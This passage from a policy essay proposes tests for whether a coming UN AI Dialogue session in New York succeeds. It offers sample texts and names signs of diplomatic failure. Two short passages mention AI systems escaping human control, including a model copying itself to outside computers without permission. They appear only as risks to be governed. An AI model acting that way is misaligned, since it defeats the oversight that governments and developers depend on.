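| Next step | By 31 December, the General Assembly decides whether the Dialogue continues | By 23 November, governments publish a draft framework on AI risk | Governments adopt the framework by 23 November, with independent oversight |

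On 4 May, an observer can give a provisional verdict from the first two rows. They can check the rest of the minimum and adequate levels by the end of 2027, but confirming the strong level takes another year.

For the adequate level, governments might agree on a sentence like this:

AI systems that escape human control, or that help people make biological weapons, could cause mass deaths. Preventing this is a priority for international cooperation.

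This would not commit anyone to a treaty or a new organisation, so a government could accept it while opposing global regulation. The strong level needs something closer to the following:

> If a model copies itself to outside computers without permission, the state where its developer is based will inform all other states within 72 hours and require the developer to suspend the model until independent testers have examined it.

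Some of the numbers are arbitrary. Three excellent promises could be worth more than five trivial ones, so an assessor also has to consider depth. The limit of four priority areas is there because governments could otherwise call all seven of the Dialogue's themes priorities. The row on help for poorer countries reflects what most governments said they wanted. A fund under the Montreal Protocol helped persuade China and India to join, and a similar bargain might give governments without AI companies a stronger reason to support safety rules.

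People who regard catastrophic risk as a distraction will object that the test ranks it too high. They could replace the danger named in the second column with a present harm, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and keep the other conditions. They should publish their version before May as well.

The minimum looks achievable because it requires little that governments have opposed. The adequate level is unlikely unless the American position changes, and the strong level would be remarkable for a two-day meeting. If the United States rejects a text that nearly everyone else accepts, the co-chairs should still publish it with the names of its supporters. The meeting would still miss the adequate level, but the list would show which government had prevented agreement, as the General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons did.

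#### What should earn no credit

Governments and companies had already announced several measures by December 2026. If they present these again in New York, the assessor should not count them:

- the American and Chinese channel for AI incidents
- California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027
- agreements that let the US government's AI testing centre evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release
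- the voluntary American framework under which developers give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release
- the UN's training network and its directory of AI projects

An extension of one of these could count. For example, if OpenAI agreed to let testers from Brazil or Kenya examine its models, that would be new.

### What would show failure

The session fails if it misses any part of the minimum. Some warning signs should be visible before it opens. If the co-chairs have not published a draft by the end of March, delegations will have barely a month to consult their capitals. Another sign is weaker verbs in successive drafts. Diplomats often dilute a text one word at a time, as when "negotiate" became "elaborate" overnight in the talks on autonomous weapons.

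Governments could also agree on a text that settles nothing. They might welcome the Scientific Panel's report, reaffirm that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and ask for further discussion. This would technically be a common understanding, but a government could sign it without accepting that any particular danger is real. The same is true of a text that mentions catastrophic risk only in a list of topics that "some participants" raised.

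High attendance would not make up for either result. Nor would leaving the hard questions to the September review, unless governments also named the questions and the states that disagreed about them.

If the New York meeting fails on catastrophic risk, as Geneva did, governments that want limits on the most dangerous systems should stop waiting for the Dialogue's next session and negotiate those limits elsewhere, perhaps through the G20. They would have no reason to close the Dialogue, which could still help countries share training, compare laws and question the Scientific Panel.
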